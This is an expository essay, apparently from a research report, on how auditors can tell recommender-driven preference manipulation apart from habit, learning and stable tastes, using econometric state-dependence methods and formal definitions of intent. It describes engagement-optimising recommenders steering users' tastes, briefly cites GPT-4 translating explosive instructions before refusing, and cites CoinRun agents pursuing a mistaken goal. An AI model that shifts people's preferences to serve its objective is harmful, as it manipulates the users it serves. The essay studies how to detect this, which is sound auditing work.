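# Separating engineered preference change from ordinary habit formation in recommender users

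## What has to be told apart, and why it is hard

A recommender system is software that picks the few items each user sees from a large catalogue, such as the next video in a feed, a row of films or a list of products. Users often end up consuming more of what the system showed them. Most arguments about this drift focus on two explanations. One is ordinary habit formation, in which repeating an activity makes it more appealing, regardless of who or what suggested it. The other is *engineered preference change*, in which the system changes what people want, and behaves as it does partly because that change served its objective. There are also several less dramatic explanations.

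Celebrity videos make up 10% of what a user of a short-video app watches in week one and 22% in week twelve. Two terms help sort out what may have happened. *Taste* means what a person would choose from a given set of options. A diner who orders fish whenever the menu offers both fish and meat has a taste for fish, even on days when the kitchen has run out. *Exposure* means what the system shows the user, whether or not she consumes it. Biscuits stacked beside a supermarket till are exposure even for a shopper who walks past them.

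At least five accounts fit the user's viewing record.

| Account | What changed by week twelve | What she would do if offered the week-one selection afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered taste | The system's estimate of her. She liked celebrity videos all along, and the early feed held few of them | Choose as she did in week one |
| Habit | Her taste, through repetition | Choose more celebrity videos |
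| Learning | Her knowledge of which celebrities and formats she enjoys | Choose more celebrity videos |
| Changed feed | Her exposure only, for instance because the platform promoted the category to everyone | Choose as she did in week one |
| System trained to move tastes | Her taste, through a feed selected partly for its effect on taste | Choose more celebrity videos |

An ordinary log never contains the right-hand column, because the app does not offer the week-one selection again. Even with that column filled in, the answer would be the same for three accounts. Learning counts as a change of taste under the definition above, although many people would say that only the user's information has changed.

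The learning account has experimental support. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations (2022)* reports a field experiment that randomised which films people encountered. People were more likely to watch a film if they were exposed to it, and an explicit recommendation doubled that effect. The researchers also measured people's beliefs about the films and found that recommendations changed those beliefs, which in turn guided choices.

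The case for engineered change starts from incentives. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content caters to them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system that optimises for long-term engagement therefore gains by steering users towards those tastes. In the paper's experiments, such a system drove simulated users' preferences to a single point, and a system that counted only the next response did the same to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

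Engineered preference change and ordinary habit formation can occur together. A system trained to change tastes can do so only by choosing what users are exposed to, and exposure changes people through repetition, learning or some similar process. Showing that a user formed a habit therefore does not show whether the system's objective rewarded forming it.

### How a recommender scores, ranks and retrains

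A *recommender policy* is the rule a system uses to decide what to show each user, given that user's history. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one on a large Chinese short-video platform. When a user opens the app or swipes, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It then predicts how long she would watch each one and whether she would like or share it. The predictions draw on features of the video, context such as the time of day, and the user's *embedding*, a long list of numbers that summarises the preferences the system has inferred from her past engagement. The system scores each video by a weighted sum of these predictions, with weights that follow the platform's business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to her phone.

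TikTok describes its own feed similarly, with some extra rules, such as replacing videos that too closely resemble their neighbours. X also ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, which covers the code X released in January 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that platforms use engagement because it gives them feedback on every item in the feed. A platform may care about revenue or about users coming back next year, but it has no good way to connect those goals to the choice of a single post.

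That feedback then changes the model. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes this process at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The system creates training examples by pairing each logged action, such as a click or a like, with the data that described the user and the item at the time of the request. Training machines use these examples to adjust the model, and every few minutes they send the embeddings that have changed to the machines that serve users. Other platforms update their models at different speeds. Luo and colleagues' platform does so in batches, while *TAGR* (2026), an account of live-stream advertising on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, describes continual training with periodic updates to the serving machines. An auditor needs to know the speed because it determines how soon a user's response can alter her own feed.

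Many of these models treat taste as fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users (2024)* gives two examples. Matrix factorisation fills in a table of users' ratings, which are assumed constant over time, and the contextual bandit, in its common form, predicts responses from an unchanging vector of preferences. Such a model has no separate place to record that a user has changed. If she starts to like celebrity videos, the update looks the same as the correction of an earlier mistake about her.

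### Why the records look alike

Suppose the user matches the average on Luo and colleagues' platform, where the feed shows about 400 videos a day and a person watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. In week one, the feed shows her 40 celebrity videos a day and she watches 12, which is 10% of her viewing. Her *conversion rate*, the share of recommended items that she watches, is 30% both for celebrity videos and overall. By week twelve, she watches about 26 celebrity videos a day, or 22% of the same total. Her viewing record would be identical whether the feed now shows 88 celebrity videos a day and she still watches 30% of them, or it still shows 40 and she now watches 66%.

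Real feeds rarely allow a clean separation, because a single click can change both the system's model of the user and the user's own interests. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) describes the loop as two updates. After each round of recommendations and clicks, the system revises its model, and the user's interest in the items may shift. The revised model changes what she sees next and therefore what she can click on, which may change her interest again.

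In one simulation, clicking an item slightly shifted a user's interest in it, and ignoring the item shifted that interest the opposite way. Every system that learned from clicks or had access to the user's interests soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to five items. A system that recommended at random also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly. The simulation assumes that interest responds to exposure, so it cannot show that real users behave this way. It does show that if they do, tastes will drift even under a feed with no objective, which would make drift alone poor evidence of engineering.

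Targeting adds a further difficulty. A recommender shows celebrity videos to people it expects to watch them, so a comparison of users who saw many with users who saw few is largely a comparison of people who differed from the start. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this problem at Netflix, using a model fitted to data from about two million American users. It examines the gap between the chance that a user watches a title recommended to her and the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. A naive comparison would attribute this whole gap to the recommender. In the model, 51.3% of the gap came from the recommended users' greater readiness to watch the title anyway, 41.9% from recommendations working better on the people who receive them, and only 6.8% from the effect that a recommendation would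 have on anybody.

Random assignment removes that problem but can leave others. Luo and colleagues studied a campaign in which celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform raised the score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Usage in those hours rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% above the control group's eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues think the campaign mainly revealed demand that the earlier feed had not fully met, and that the system then adjusted. But treated users also became more likely to play recommended videos in almost every category, which could result from either better selection of videos within each category or a stronger attachment to the app. The researchers favour better selection but acknowledge they cannot fully exclude attachment.

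The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay objects to asking whether the algorithm or the user is responsible, because rabbit holes and similar patterns emerge from the interaction of the two. This describes the loop correctly, and it counts against dividing the rise from 10% to 22% into a user's part and a machine's part that would each exist without the other. We can still ask the narrower question of how the tastes of similar users would differ if they had spent the twelve weeks with a different policy. That question has an answer even when user and system influence each other at every step.

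### An older problem in economics

Economists studied the statistical side of this problem long before recommenders existed. People who worked last year are more likely than others to work this year, and people who were unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, James Heckman (1981) distinguished two reasons for this. Under *state dependence*, the past event changes what happens next, as when someone enters a café to escape the rain and returns the following week because of that visit. *Heterogeneity* means lasting differences between people. If one neighbour has always drunk coffee and another never has, yesterday's cup predicts today's without causing it. Heckman called the pattern "spurious state dependence" when an analyst mistakes such differences for an effect of the past. In his data on married women's employment, methods that handled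 the differences badly greatly overstated the effect of earlier work.

Heckman explained the distinction with urns of red and black balls, and a variant of his example shows how hard the distinction is to make. Each evening, every person in a large group either plays a celebrity video or does not. In one version, each person has a fixed chance of playing one, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, everyone starts with an identical urn holding one red and one black ball. Each evening, a person draws a ball, plays a video if the ball is red, and puts it back with another ball of the same colour.

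In both versions, half the group plays on the first evening. Two thirds of those players play again on the second, and three quarters of those who played both times play on the third. The versions match for histories of any length, so no test on the histories alone can distinguish fixed differences between people from an effect of past choices. An outside event can separate the two. If a fault in the app forces a random half of the group to skip an evening, and skipping counts as drawing black, the people with urns will play less afterwards and the people with fixed chances will not.

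Heckman counts a past event as a true cause when it changes a person's preferences or the prices or constraints she faces. A feed that fills with celebrity videos after one click has changed the user's options. An analyst could therefore find strong, genuine state dependence in her viewing even if her taste had not changed.

Marketing researchers took up the same distinction to study brand loyalty, using shop checkout records that follow a household's purchases for years. *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand* (Keane, 2013) reviews this work. Households return to the same brands partly because of lasting tastes, or passing ones that take some weeks to fade. When a past purchase does cause the next one, the reason may be habit, learning about quality through trial, stocks left in the cupboard or the cost of switching. An influential 1983 model by Guadagni and Little summarised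 each household's past purchases in a weighted average that gave older ones less weight. Economists use a similar quantity, the *habit stock*, which is a running total of past consumption that fades over time and makes consuming again more appealing. For example, a person who has taken sugar in their tea every day for a year misses it badly in the first week without it and much less after two months.

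Keane also explains that firms care because, if past purchases cause later ones, a discount today raises demand tomorrow. A recommender whose objective counts future engagement has a similar reason to expose users to items now. But a feed, unlike a supermarket shelf, differs between users and changes in response to what each one does, so methods built for checkout data have to account for this when applied to feeds.

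An auditor can first specify the claim, since "the app changed her" may refer to her feed, her taste or the purpose behind the change, and each needs its own comparison. The auditor next estimates how much past choices affect present ones, after controlling for lasting differences between people. Any remaining effect may still come from learning, switching costs or advertising, so the auditor has to rule these out before calling it habit. Records of what the user was shown then help to separate changes in the feed from changes in how the user responds. An experiment that gives every group the same options can fill in the missing right-hand column of the table above. If it shows that the system changed tastes, the auditor can examine the system's objective to see whether the policy was selected partly because it changed them.

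## Choosing the claim to test and the baseline to test it against

Someone who says that an app "changed" the viewer of celebrity videos could be making any of four claims. Each needs more evidence than the one above it in the table.

| Claim | Meaning | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | The feed caused her to watch more celebrity videos | A comparison of similar users, ideally randomised, under different feeds |
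| Taste | From the same options, she now picks more celebrity videos than she would have after a baseline feed | The same comparison, with choices measured on a *common test feed*, an identical set of options for every group |
| Selection | The firm or its training process arrived at this policy partly because it would change her taste | Evidence of how the policy would have differed if it had no effect on taste |
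| Intent | People at the firm wanted to change her taste and acted to bring that about | Evidence of what those people believed and aimed at, such as internal documents |

The consumption claim can be true even if users' tastes don't change. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, includes a model in which recommending a title adds a bonus to its appeal at the moment of choice. Suppose a user values a thriller at 5 and a comedy at 4, and the bonus is 2. She watches the comedy when Netflix recommends it and the thriller otherwise, though the value she places on each film stays the same. The effect on viewing can also outlast the recommendation if the system adjusts to the new feedback, as Luo and colleagues think happened after the bedtime campaign.

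Records of what users saw and chose can support the consumption claim and, with a good experiment, the taste claim, but they cannot show that a firm engineered the change. Once a policy is running, what people watch depends on what it shows them and how they respond, not on why the firm adopted it. Suppose one firm trains a system to maximise a year's engagement, while at another firm an editor who is fond of celebrities writes the identical rule by hand. Only the first firm could have engineered its users' tastes, but similar users would behave identically at both firms, so every statistic computed from their choices would be the same.

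The claim about intent is also separate. Engineers may train a system to raise viewing over a year without considering users' tastes, and the training may still produce a policy that works by changing those tastes. Conversely, a manager may try to make users fonder of the firm's own shows and fail, in which case the audit would find no change to explain.

### What "because" means

The selection claim needs a definition of "because" that does not depend on attributing intentions to the recommender, and a counterfactual provides one. A change in taste is engineered if the policy would have been different if it had no effect on taste. Otherwise, the change is a side effect, however large it is.

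This test adapts formal work on intention. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a close variant, in which an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to produce that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. The car's destruction is a side effect, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

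In a small example of this, a feed picks one video a week for a user over two weeks, and its objective is the expected number she plays. She plays a drama 60% of the time. She initially plays a celebrity video 50% of the time, but seeing one in week one raises this to 80% in week two. The table gives the expected number of plays with the feed's effect on her taste included, and then with that effect removed in two different ways.

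| Week one, week two | As things stand | Her taste cannot move | Her taste shifts whatever she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama, drama | 1.2 | **1.2** | 1.2 |
| Drama, celebrity | 1.1 | 1.1 | **1.4** |
| Celebrity, drama | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Celebrity, celebrity | **1.3** | 1.0 | 1.3 |

As things stand, showing the user two celebrity videos scores highest. If her taste could not change, two dramas would score highest. If it were going to change anyway, a drama followed by a celebrity video would. Removing the recommendations' effect on her taste changes the best policy in both cases, so the shift in taste is part of the reason for the system's choice. If she instead played celebrity videos 65% of the time from the start, with the same rise to 80%, two celebrity videos would score highest in all three cases, and the shift would be a side effect. She sees the same feed in both versions and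 ends with the same taste for celebrity videos.

Whether an auditor concludes that a policy was chosen to shift taste depends on which alternatives the auditor considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he took the job for both reasons, but if it was another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he took it only to impress her. Similarly, an auditor who compares a policy only with rivals that shift taste just as much cannot identify the shift as a reason for choosing it, so the comparison has to include a workable policy that shifts taste less.

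An auditor can also miss engineering when a policy has overlapping reasons. Suppose a feed raises engagement both by changing tastes and by keeping users away from a rival app, and either effect alone is large enough to justify the policy. Removing the effect on taste would then leave the policy unchanged, even though that effect counted in its favour. Both formal accounts cover such cases by using the smallest set of outcomes that, once fixed together, would make some other action at least as good. An auditor would have to switch off the two effects separately and then together.

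A diagram can sometimes rule out the selection claim before any test is run. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use diagrams with arrows from each variable to those it affects. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. Such an incentive can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the variable, to the score. In their example, posts affect a user's opinions, and her opinions affect the clicks that make up the score, so the path exists. They suggest removing the path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The model has to predict what she would have clicked before earlier posts influenced her.

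Such a diagram must also include the staff who choose between versions of the system. For a model trained only on the next click, there may be no path through users' future taste. But if the firm then keeps whichever version performs best in a three-month retention test, that choice creates one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a path shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and that removing the path does not prevent side effects. Their definition also concerns optimal policies, and a trained recommender may be far from optimal.

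Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which researchers fix the outcome and see whether the policy changes. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its route. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course. Both kinds of agent head for the right-hand end when the coin is there, so watching them play ordinary levels would not distinguish them.

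The equivalent for a recommender would be to retrain it with users' tastes held fixed, which requires access to the training process. The test can mislead if fixing the outcome also changes something else. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test would imply that GPT-4 translated the text to teach him.

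### Five baselines

The taste claim needs a baseline because tastes change under any feed, and even with no feed. Suppose a platform randomly assigns users to different conditions for twelve weeks, then offers everyone the same test selection. Users of the current feed pick celebrity videos 30% of the time. The invented figures below show how much the apparent effect depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Share picked | Apparent effect | What the comparison captures |
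|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tastes (the same users in week one) | 20% | +10 points | Everything that happened in twelve weeks, including news and the season |
| Random feed | 22% | +8 points | All of the platform's selection, against a diet that mirrors the catalogue |
| Chronological feed | 25% | +5 points | Ranking, but not past recommendations that influenced whom she follows |
| Frozen feed | 28% | +2 points | Only what the system has learned since the freeze |
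| No system | 16% | +14 points | The whole platform, and whatever people do instead |

Carroll and colleagues call initial tastes a "very crude" baseline, since people change their preferences all the time. A system that optimised for closeness to initial tastes would try to keep its users from changing at all. Their ideal baseline is the tastes a user would develop if she had access to all content and could process it. Nobody can observe such a user, so they substitute the tastes she would develop under random recommendations and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They then measure how far a policy departs from this reference:

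D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

xₜ describes the item she chooses at time t under the policy, uₜ is her taste at that time, and sₜ is the taste she would have had under the random feed. Multiplying xₜ by a taste gives the item's value to someone with that taste. E averages over possible outcomes, and Σ sums over time steps. If a celebrity video is worth 0.8 to her now and would have been worth 0.5 after a random feed, that step adds 0.3 to D.

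The formula counts only the items she chooses. If the feed never shows drama and her liking for it declines, D does not include that loss. Steps can also cancel each other out, because an item she has grown tired of contributes a negative amount. To measure the whole change, an auditor needs a test selection that includes items the feed left out.

Carroll and colleagues also build the idea into training by adding two terms to the usual engagement objective. One is the value of the chosen items under the user's initial tastes, and the other is their value under the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed. A policy then scores poorly if its items appeal only to tastes it created. The researchers accept that this will penalise some harmless policies, because no list of safe changes is complete.

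Calling a random feed "natural" is an overstatement, because the feed is itself a policy that shows each category in proportion to its share of the catalogue. That share depends on what creators upload, and creators respond to what the recommender has rewarded. Repetition affects users of a random feed too, and tastes drifted under one in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. Many people would also find a random feed tedious, so those who last twelve weeks may be unusual. A random feed can still serve as a comparison, but a difference from it does not mean that users have departed from their true selves.

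Engineers can freeze a feed by no longer updating the model, or by also freezing the user history that the model receives. If they only stop updating the model, it still receives each user's latest clicks, so the feed keeps adapting to that user.

Removing the system changes much more than the ranking. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment that had people deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US election. Participants followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. They gave up all of Facebook, including the contact with friends it provides, so these effects cannot be attributed to its recommender.

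Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting a system's influence relative to a reference policy. At each step, they would measure the distance between the average tastes expected under the system's policy and those expected under the reference. They would limit both the distance at any single step and the running total. They leave open how to measure distance, where to set the limits and which reference to use, though they suggest a human tutor might be a suitable reference for an educational system. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction.

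When tastes can't be observed directly, Kanwal and Tran would compare people's choices in a fixed context, in effect a common test feed. An auditor who applied their measure to a whole population could miss a feed that pushed half its users one way and half the other, because the averages would match. The limits also apply regardless of what caused the change, so a breach would support the taste claim but would not settle the selection claim.

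The most useful baseline is usually the feed that the firm would realistically have run instead, because an audit can affect the firm's choice between the two. Auditors should name this baseline before they see any results, since the table shows how easily someone could pick a flattering one afterwards. The selection claim needs a different baseline, which is the policy that the same process would have produced if users' tastes could not respond to recommendations.

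### If tastes never change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. Their reason was that "her tastes changed" fits any behaviour, so an analyst who accepts it stops looking for causes. Ruling it out forces the analyst to find a change in her circumstances, such as prices, income or skills, and that change can then be used to make predictions.

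In their model, people want things that they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill. A listener produces music appreciation from hours of listening and a stock of "consumption capital", the ability to enjoy music that she has built up through past listening. As the stock grows, each hour yields more appreciation. Because she needs less time to produce the same appreciation, she chooses to consume more of it, although she values it just as she always did. With heroin, past use instead reduces the euphoria that a dose yields. If a user's demand for euphoria barely falls as the amount of heroin needed to produce it rises, he takes more heroin and gets less euphoria.

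Mises Daily objects that this rules out changes of taste by definition, because it calls them changes in consumption capital. The objection is fair about the vocabulary, but the model also predicts, for instance, that a price rise will reduce use of a harmfully addictive good only slightly and use of a beneficially addictive one much more. Stigler and Becker themselves say that their thesis cannot be proved directly and that economists should judge it by how useful its results are.

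If they are right, the auditor's measurements barely change. A viewer who has learned who the celebrities are and follows the running jokes will choose more celebrity videos from the test selection, which still counts as a change of taste. The auditor can also still test for engineering by asking whether the policy would have been different if it had built no consumption capital.

However, the auditor can no longer object that the system gave the viewer new desires, and has to ask what kind of capital it built. That capital might make her time more enjoyable, as with music, or less enjoyable, as with heroin. It might also be useless outside the platform, in which case the firm gains because she would lose the skill by leaving. The prediction about prices could help distinguish these cases, but users of a free app give time and attention instead of money, so an experimenter would have to vary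 something like the number of adverts before a video.

### Constructed preferences and second-order desires

Users may have no settled taste for an auditor to measure. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. In one study, researchers at a Las Vegas casino offered gamblers two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 88% of the time they set a higher selling price on the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

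A feed might appear to change users' taste when they choose videos from a list, but not when they rate the same videos. That would weaken any claim to have found their true preferences, though a randomised comparison doesn't depend on such a claim. If every group does the same task, a difference between groups still comes from their feeds, although it may apply only to that way of choosing. The task can still bias the comparison. A feed that plays videos automatically might accustom people to accepting whatever comes first, and if the test lists celebrity videos first, researchers would mistake this habit for a taste for celebrities. Shuffling the order and adding a second kind of task would help to expose the problem.

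Slovic also describes market experiments that eliminated these reversals through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Feeds involve a lot of repetition but no such penalties, so auditors should not assume that experienced users have consistent tastes.

Another response is to judge a feed by what its users want to want. Philosophers call these wishes *second-order desires*, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders frustrate such desires because they rely on behaviour, which does not reveal them. Someone who stays on a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time or have stopped scrolling to talk to a spouse. Brown cites an experiment that let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. 78% set binding limits without any reward for doing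 so and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

These results are good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would like, but second-order desires are not a neutral baseline, because a feed can influence them too. Brown describes a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify recommended more and more films, series and music with lesbian or bisexual themes, and treats this as one way recommenders can help people understand themselves. Kanwal and Tran would require that a person, judging by her final preferences, endorse what has happened to her. If that were the only requirement, a system that had changed her standards along with her viewing would pass.

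Auditors can reduce this problem by asking users, before an experiment begins, what they would like to watch more and less of. The answers help auditors judge whether users welcome a change, but not whether anyone engineered it. An engineered change can be welcome, as when a language course sets out to make its students love French and they are delighted that it succeeds.

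## Estimating how much past choices cause present ones

Economists usually estimate the effect of past choices with a model of *utility*, a number for how appealing an option is to a person at the moment of choice. The person takes the option with the highest utility. In the standard model, the utility of option j to person i on occasion t is:

uᵢⱼₜ = αᵢⱼ + γsᵢⱼₜ + βxᵢⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

| Term | Meaning | For the viewer of celebrity videos |
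|---|---|---|
| αᵢⱼ | A lasting taste for the option, which differs between people | She has always enjoyed gossip |
| γsᵢⱼₜ | s is 1 if she chose the option last time and 0 otherwise. γ, the *state-dependence coefficient*, is the appeal that this adds | She watched a celebrity video last time |
| βxᵢⱼₜ | Other influences that the analyst can record, weighted by β | The app put the video at the top of her screen |
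| εᵢⱼₜ | A random shock, which covers everything else | A friend has just mentioned the celebrity |

Heterogeneity enters through α and state dependence through γ. Most of the difficulty arises because the analyst has records of s and x but not of α or ε. The analyst also has to decide whether "last time" in a feed means the previous video, session or day. A coefficient for the previous video may reflect little more than the user's mood that evening.

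Under the usual assumption about the shape of the shocks, which gives the *logit* model, γ adds to the log odds. Suppose there are only two categories, A and B, and a user who last chose B picks A half the time. If γ is 0.51, having last chosen A multiplies her odds of picking A by about 1.67, so she picks it 62.5% of the time. Here γ is the whole difference in log odds between having last chosen A and having last chosen B. Some models instead give each category its own loyalty bonus, and the same data then produce a coefficient half as large.

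### How stable tastes imitate habit

Suppose 1,000 users choose between A and B twice, and their first choice has no effect on their second. Half are fans of A and pick it with probability 0.8 each time, while the other half pick it with probability 0.2. On the first occasion, 400 fans and 100 non-fans choose A. On the second, 320 of those fans and 20 of those non-fans choose it again, or 68% of the 500 who began with A. Of the 500 who began with B, only 160 choose A next, or 32%.

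An analyst who assumed everyone had the same taste would conclude that a single choice of A more than doubles the chance of choosing it again, and would report a γ of 1.51. The true value is zero, because the first choice only helps identify the users who already liked A.

Longer histories help distinguish lasting differences in taste from the effect of the last choice. In this group, people who have just chosen A twice choose it again 76% of the time, while people who chose B and then A do so 50% of the time. If everyone had the same taste and only the last choice mattered, both figures would be 68%. Keane explains that choices before the last one help predict the next if people have lasting differences in taste, but not if only the last choice matters. Both probably affect real users, so the analyst needs a way to estimate γ while allowing tastes to differ.

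Estimating a separate taste for each person fails when each person makes only a few choices. For someone who picked A on all four recorded occasions, the estimated taste for A would be infinitely strong. Errors in these estimates carry over into the estimate of γ, and adding more people does not remove them. Statisticians call this the *incidental parameter problem*. Analysts therefore either estimate how tastes are distributed across the population or find comparisons in which the tastes cancel out.

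### Estimating the distribution of tastes

Many studies assume that tastes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and estimate its centre and spread along with γ. This assumption can make differences in taste look like effects of past choices. If some households love a brand and others dislike it, a bell curve puts too many households in the middle. The estimate of γ then comes out positive to account for the many households that always buy the brand and the many that never do.

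Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, tested whether brand loyalty still appears when a model describes differences between households more flexibly. They used the supermarket purchases of 429 households that bought tub margarine and 355 that bought refrigerated orange juice between 1993 and 1995, with about ten purchases per household in each category. Their model described how taste, price sensitivity and loyalty vary between households by combining five bell curves, which can form several peaks or a long tail. The estimated tastes for one margarine brand, Shedd's, formed two peaks. Using ten curves instead of five did not improve the model.

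They compared models using a score that rewards fit and penalises needless complexity. In the orange juice data, adding a loyalty term raised the score by 1,315 points in a model where all households had the same tastes, but by only 94 in a model where tastes could vary flexibly. Most of the apparent evidence for loyalty had therefore come from differences between households. A gain of 94 points is still large, because each point multiplies the odds in favour of a model by about 2.7.

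Dubé and colleagues then shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips and fitted the model again. Shuffling removes any effect of the last purchase but leaves lasting tastes intact. The 1,000 users above would still show 68% and 32%, so a loyalty term that only reflected taste would improve the score as much as before. In the margarine data, the term no longer improved the score. In the orange juice data, it still added 25 points, which suggests that even this flexible model may have missed some small differences in taste that the loyalty term then captured.

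Dividing the loyalty coefficient by the price coefficient expresses loyalty in money. For the median household, having bought a brand last time was worth 28% of the average price for margarine and 21% for orange juice. The value varied widely among households. For margarine, loyalty was worth 4% of the price or less to a tenth of households, and 75% or more to a quarter of them.

### Ruling out passing moods

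Shuffling cannot distinguish an effect of past choices from tastes that drift. Someone following a celebrity's trial may watch celebrity videos for a week and then stop, although no video caused her to watch the next. *Serially correlated* shocks, which carry over from one occasion to another, produce runs like this, and shuffling breaks them up just as it would break up runs produced by habit. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) makes the same point that a positive result on any test of whether order matters rules out stable tastes as the only explanation but leaves both drifting tastes and state dependence possible.

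To separate them, an analyst can look for something that changed the past choice but doesn't otherwise affect the present one. The econometrician Gary Chamberlain proposed this approach in the 1980s. For example, a discount may have led a household to try a brand last month. Last month's price should then help predict this month's choice if past purchases matter, but not if the household's persistence comes only from moods. Dubé and colleagues added the prices at the previous purchase to the model without a loyalty term, which raised its score by 58 points for margarine and 139 for orange juice.

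Keane gives several reasons why past prices might affect current purchases without any state dependence. Shoppers may judge today's price against the one they remember, wait for a sale if they have learned to expect one, or take a history of high prices as a sign of quality. The test can also miss real state dependence. When buyers learn about brands by using them, the well-known brands may charge more, which can hide the link between low past prices and later purchases.

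Dubé and colleagues therefore ran another test that used discounts more directly. Shops don't time their sales to one household's moods. If moods explained persistence, a household that switched brands for a discount should switch back once the price returned to normal. Estimated loyalty after a discounted purchase was almost the same as after a full-price one for orange juice, and slightly weaker for margarine. This is good evidence that the purchase itself affected later choices, though the effect could still come from search costs or learning, which the researchers tested separately.

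A platform can create the equivalent of a discount by moving an item up the feed for randomly chosen users, then check whether they still favour it later. The later feed must be the same for everyone, because the recommender will have adjusted to the extra plays.

### Comparing sequences

Chamberlain also helped to develop a method that needs no assumption about how tastes are distributed. It compares people who made the same choices in a different order, and builds on earlier work by the statistician David Cox. Suppose 300 users chose A-A-B-B over four occasions and 180 chose A-B-A-B. Both groups started with A, ended with B and chose each category twice. In the two-category logit model, the logarithm of 300/180, which is 0.51, is an estimate of γ.

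To see why, suppose a user who has just chosen B has odds k of choosing A next, and that having just chosen A instead multiplies those odds by g. Her probability of choosing A is k/(1 + k) after B and kg/(1 + kg) after A. Both sequences begin with A, which leaves three choices to account for.

| Choice | A-A-B-B | Probability | A-B-A-B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | A after A | kg/(1 + kg) | B after A | 1/(1 + kg) |
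| Third | B after A | 1/(1 + kg) | A after B | k/(1 + k) |
| Fourth | B after B | 1/(1 + k) | B after A | 1/(1 + kg) |

Each sequence contains two choices made after A and one made after B, so multiplying down the columns gives both the same denominator, (1 + kg)²(1 + k). The numerators are kg and k. Dividing the first by the second cancels k and leaves g, whose logarithm is γ. Since the ratio is the same for a devoted fan of A as for someone who rarely picks it, it holds for any mixture of the two.

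The comparison correctly shows no effect of habit for the 1,000 users who have no habits. Fans and non-fans both produce each sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, so the expected counts are equal and the logarithm of their ratio is zero.

Three choices are not enough to separate g from k, because the ratio of A-A-B to A-B-A among users who start with A still depends on k. If g is 1.67, the ratio is 1.25 for someone who picks A half the time after B, and 1.09 for someone who picks it 80% of the time. *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (Honoré and Weidner, 2020) proves that no other combination of sequences this short would separate them in this model.

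The comparison also excludes everyone who never switches, which can be most of the sample. With 300 and 180 users, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about 0.33 to 0.70, even if those 480 came from the records of many thousands of people.

Two of the assumptions matter especially for feeds. The first is that shocks are independent. If a user's moods last for a couple of days, she will produce A-A-B-B more often than A-B-A-B, and the analyst will mistake her moods for habit. The second is that only the most recent choice affects the next one. In the earlier urn example, each play permanently adds a ball to the urn, so past choices have a real and lasting effect. Yet A-A-B-B and A-B-A-B each occur with probability 1/30, so the comparison gives a γ of zero. An estimate near zero therefore does not rule out a habit stock that builds up slowly and hardly fades.

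### When circumstances change between choices

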